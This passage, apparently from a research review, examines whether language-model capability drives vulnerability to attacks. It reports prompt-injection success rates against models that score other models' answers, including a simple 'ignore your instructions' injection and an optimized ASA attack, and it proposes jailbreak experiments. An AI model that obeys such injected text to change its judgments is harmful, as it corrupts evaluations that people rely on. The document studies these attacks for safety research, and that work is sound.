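Maloyan attacked language models that score other models' answers, using 200 prompts per model. An attack succeeded if it changed a score by at least two points or reversed a comparison. The simplest attack told the model to ignore its instructions and give a score. The strongest, called ASA, searched for a better prompt with up to 1,000 queries. The success rates, with margins of error of 6 to 7 percentage points, were:

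| Model | Simple injection | ASA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 4 billion parameters | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion parameters | 57.5% | 72.3% |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion parameters | 60.1% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4 | 32.4% | 45.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.8% | 42.9% |

For simple injection, the highest rate is 2.2 times the lowest. This ratio is slightly above the formula's limit, but sampling error could explain the excess. ASA succeeded almost equally often against the two Gemma models despite their different sizes, which shows that size can have little effect.

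The theorem needs no such fitting, but its bound can rule out almost nothing. In a small test on GPT-4o-mini, Maloyan made one or two harmless edits at a time to 20 prompts, and the full response stayed the same only 5% of the time. If any change in the text counts as a changed decision, $R$ is at most about 0.05 on this sample, and the upper bound on the attack success rate is about 95% or higher. The bound could be much tighter for a narrower decision, such as whether to refuse a request. In either case, it contains no measure of capability, so it relates vulnerability to stability rather than to how useful the model is.

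### An experiment that could test a causal link

Testing whether capability causes vulnerability requires changing capability while keeping other influences fixed. An experimenter could train some copies of a base model further on programming and give the other copies the same amount of training on text that does not improve their programming score. All copies would then go through the same safety training. Attackers who did not know which copy they were facing would attack each one until half of a fixed set of harmful requests had succeeded.

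If models that were better at programming could consistently be broken with fewer queries, across several random seeds and model families, the result would support a causal link. To separate capability from the method of improving it, the experimenter would also have to raise the same score another way, such as by using a larger model. If extra programming data made models easier to attack but extra parameters made them harder, the cause would be the method of improvement rather than capability itself.

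The reverse experiment is to change vulnerability and measure whether capability changes too. Howe and colleagues came close to this with adversarial training, which sharply reduced attack success while accuracy usually stayed the same or rose. However, they measured capability only as accuracy on a single classification task. A test of a general-purpose model would also have to cover abilities that the training might have damaged, such as following long instructions or using tools.

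Safety training is hard to keep fixed across models of different capability. Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to become equally robust, so the same examples can have a greater effect on a more capable model. If every model gets the same examples, the measured effect of capability will include this faster learning. Training each model until it refuses the same share of unattacked harmful requests would remove at least part of it. The two designs measure different effects and could give opposite results.
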